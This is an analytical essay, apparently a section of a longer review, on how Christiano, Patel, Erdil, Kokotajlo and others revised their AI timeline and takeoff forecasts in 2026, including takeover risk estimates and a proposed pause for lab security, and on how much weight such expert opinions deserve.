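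Later in 2023, Christiano put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026, he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists two things that changed his view: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

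Weaker systems did become useful first, as Christiano predicted, but he now sees very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". If superintelligence arrived within a year and quickly sped up the whole economy, takeoff would be fast by the economic test he proposed in 2018. It could still count as gradual if slow factories held back economic growth.

He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Better security would take at least several months, and possibly 6 to 12. Without it, a company that slowed down during an intelligence explosion could have its models stolen by someone who kept developing them, and would then feel unable to keep waiting.

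This is a serious problem for any plan to hurry now and slow down at the end. Such a plan assumes that a leading company will still be able to stop when it matters, but Christiano argues that someone has to do months of dull security work first. The pause he proposes would not restrict chip purchases, so some compute would accumulate. If OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year, a pause of 6 to 12 months would leave it with two to four times as much compute to use on the same algorithms. That is a real overhang, though far smaller than those described in arguments against a long ban.

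Christiano's advice has changed less than his forecast, since he already thought in 2023 that faster progress was harmful on balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's view remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing.

### Patel's shorter forecast and Erdil's longer one

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, had been one of the better-known doubters of short timelines. Until earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, mainly because models could not learn on the job as people do. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress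 in mathematics.

Patel has changed his mind about timelines and the feedback loop, but not about how useful present models are in an ordinary job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, because models' inability to learn makes them less productive. But he now expects AI to get there through AI research.

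Ege Erdil has changed his mind less. In April 2025 he and a colleague told Patel that full automation was probably at least twenty years away and that they found an intelligence explosion implausible. They said the phrase was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because it singles out one of many inputs that had to improve together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

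Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that this gap was not very important, though Patel had expected a debate. They thought that a one-in-five chance of something so drastic within about two years calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence would need a global treaty. People can therefore reach similar conclusions about what to do without agreeing on takeoff speed. The two also offered predictions for 2027 as a test of their views. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

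### How much these opinions are worth

Recent forecasts about AI have often been wrong, mostly because they underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

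These errors are a good reason to move the panel's date for AGI earlier than 2050. They are a weaker reason to expect a fast takeoff, because most of them concerned what models could do over the next year or two. Superforecasters may have been wrong about programming tests and still be right that power stations take a long time to build.

The changes of mind in November also deserve less weight than their number suggests. METR's assessment and the run of mathematical results prompted several of them, so those people were reacting to much of the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many were correcting their earlier mistake of not believing what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half and worries that others are now overreacting. News coverage can also make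 the shift look larger, because experts who still expect superintelligence in 2045 rarely make headlines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline about experts who think it may arrive as soon as next year.

Self-interest bears differently on Altman's and Christiano's positions. Altman's proposal would bind his competitors as well as OpenAI. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he spoke as a private citizen and asked for something that would cost the company a great deal, so self-interest is unlikely to explain his position. He also admitted that few people share his view.

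There is almost no expert opinion on the central claim of 2023, that reaching AGI earlier would make takeoff slower. The surveys covered when AGI will come and whether progress will then accelerate, but not this claim. Comparing the takeoff forecasts of people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late wouldn't test it either, because beliefs about how hard AGI is to build affect forecasts of both timing and takeoff speed. A survey would have to ask respondents to hold that difficulty fixed and estimate how many months a one-year delay would cut from takeoff. Christiano's rough estimate of half a month lost for each month of delay is still one of the few public answers, and he gave it before the evidence that changed his mind.
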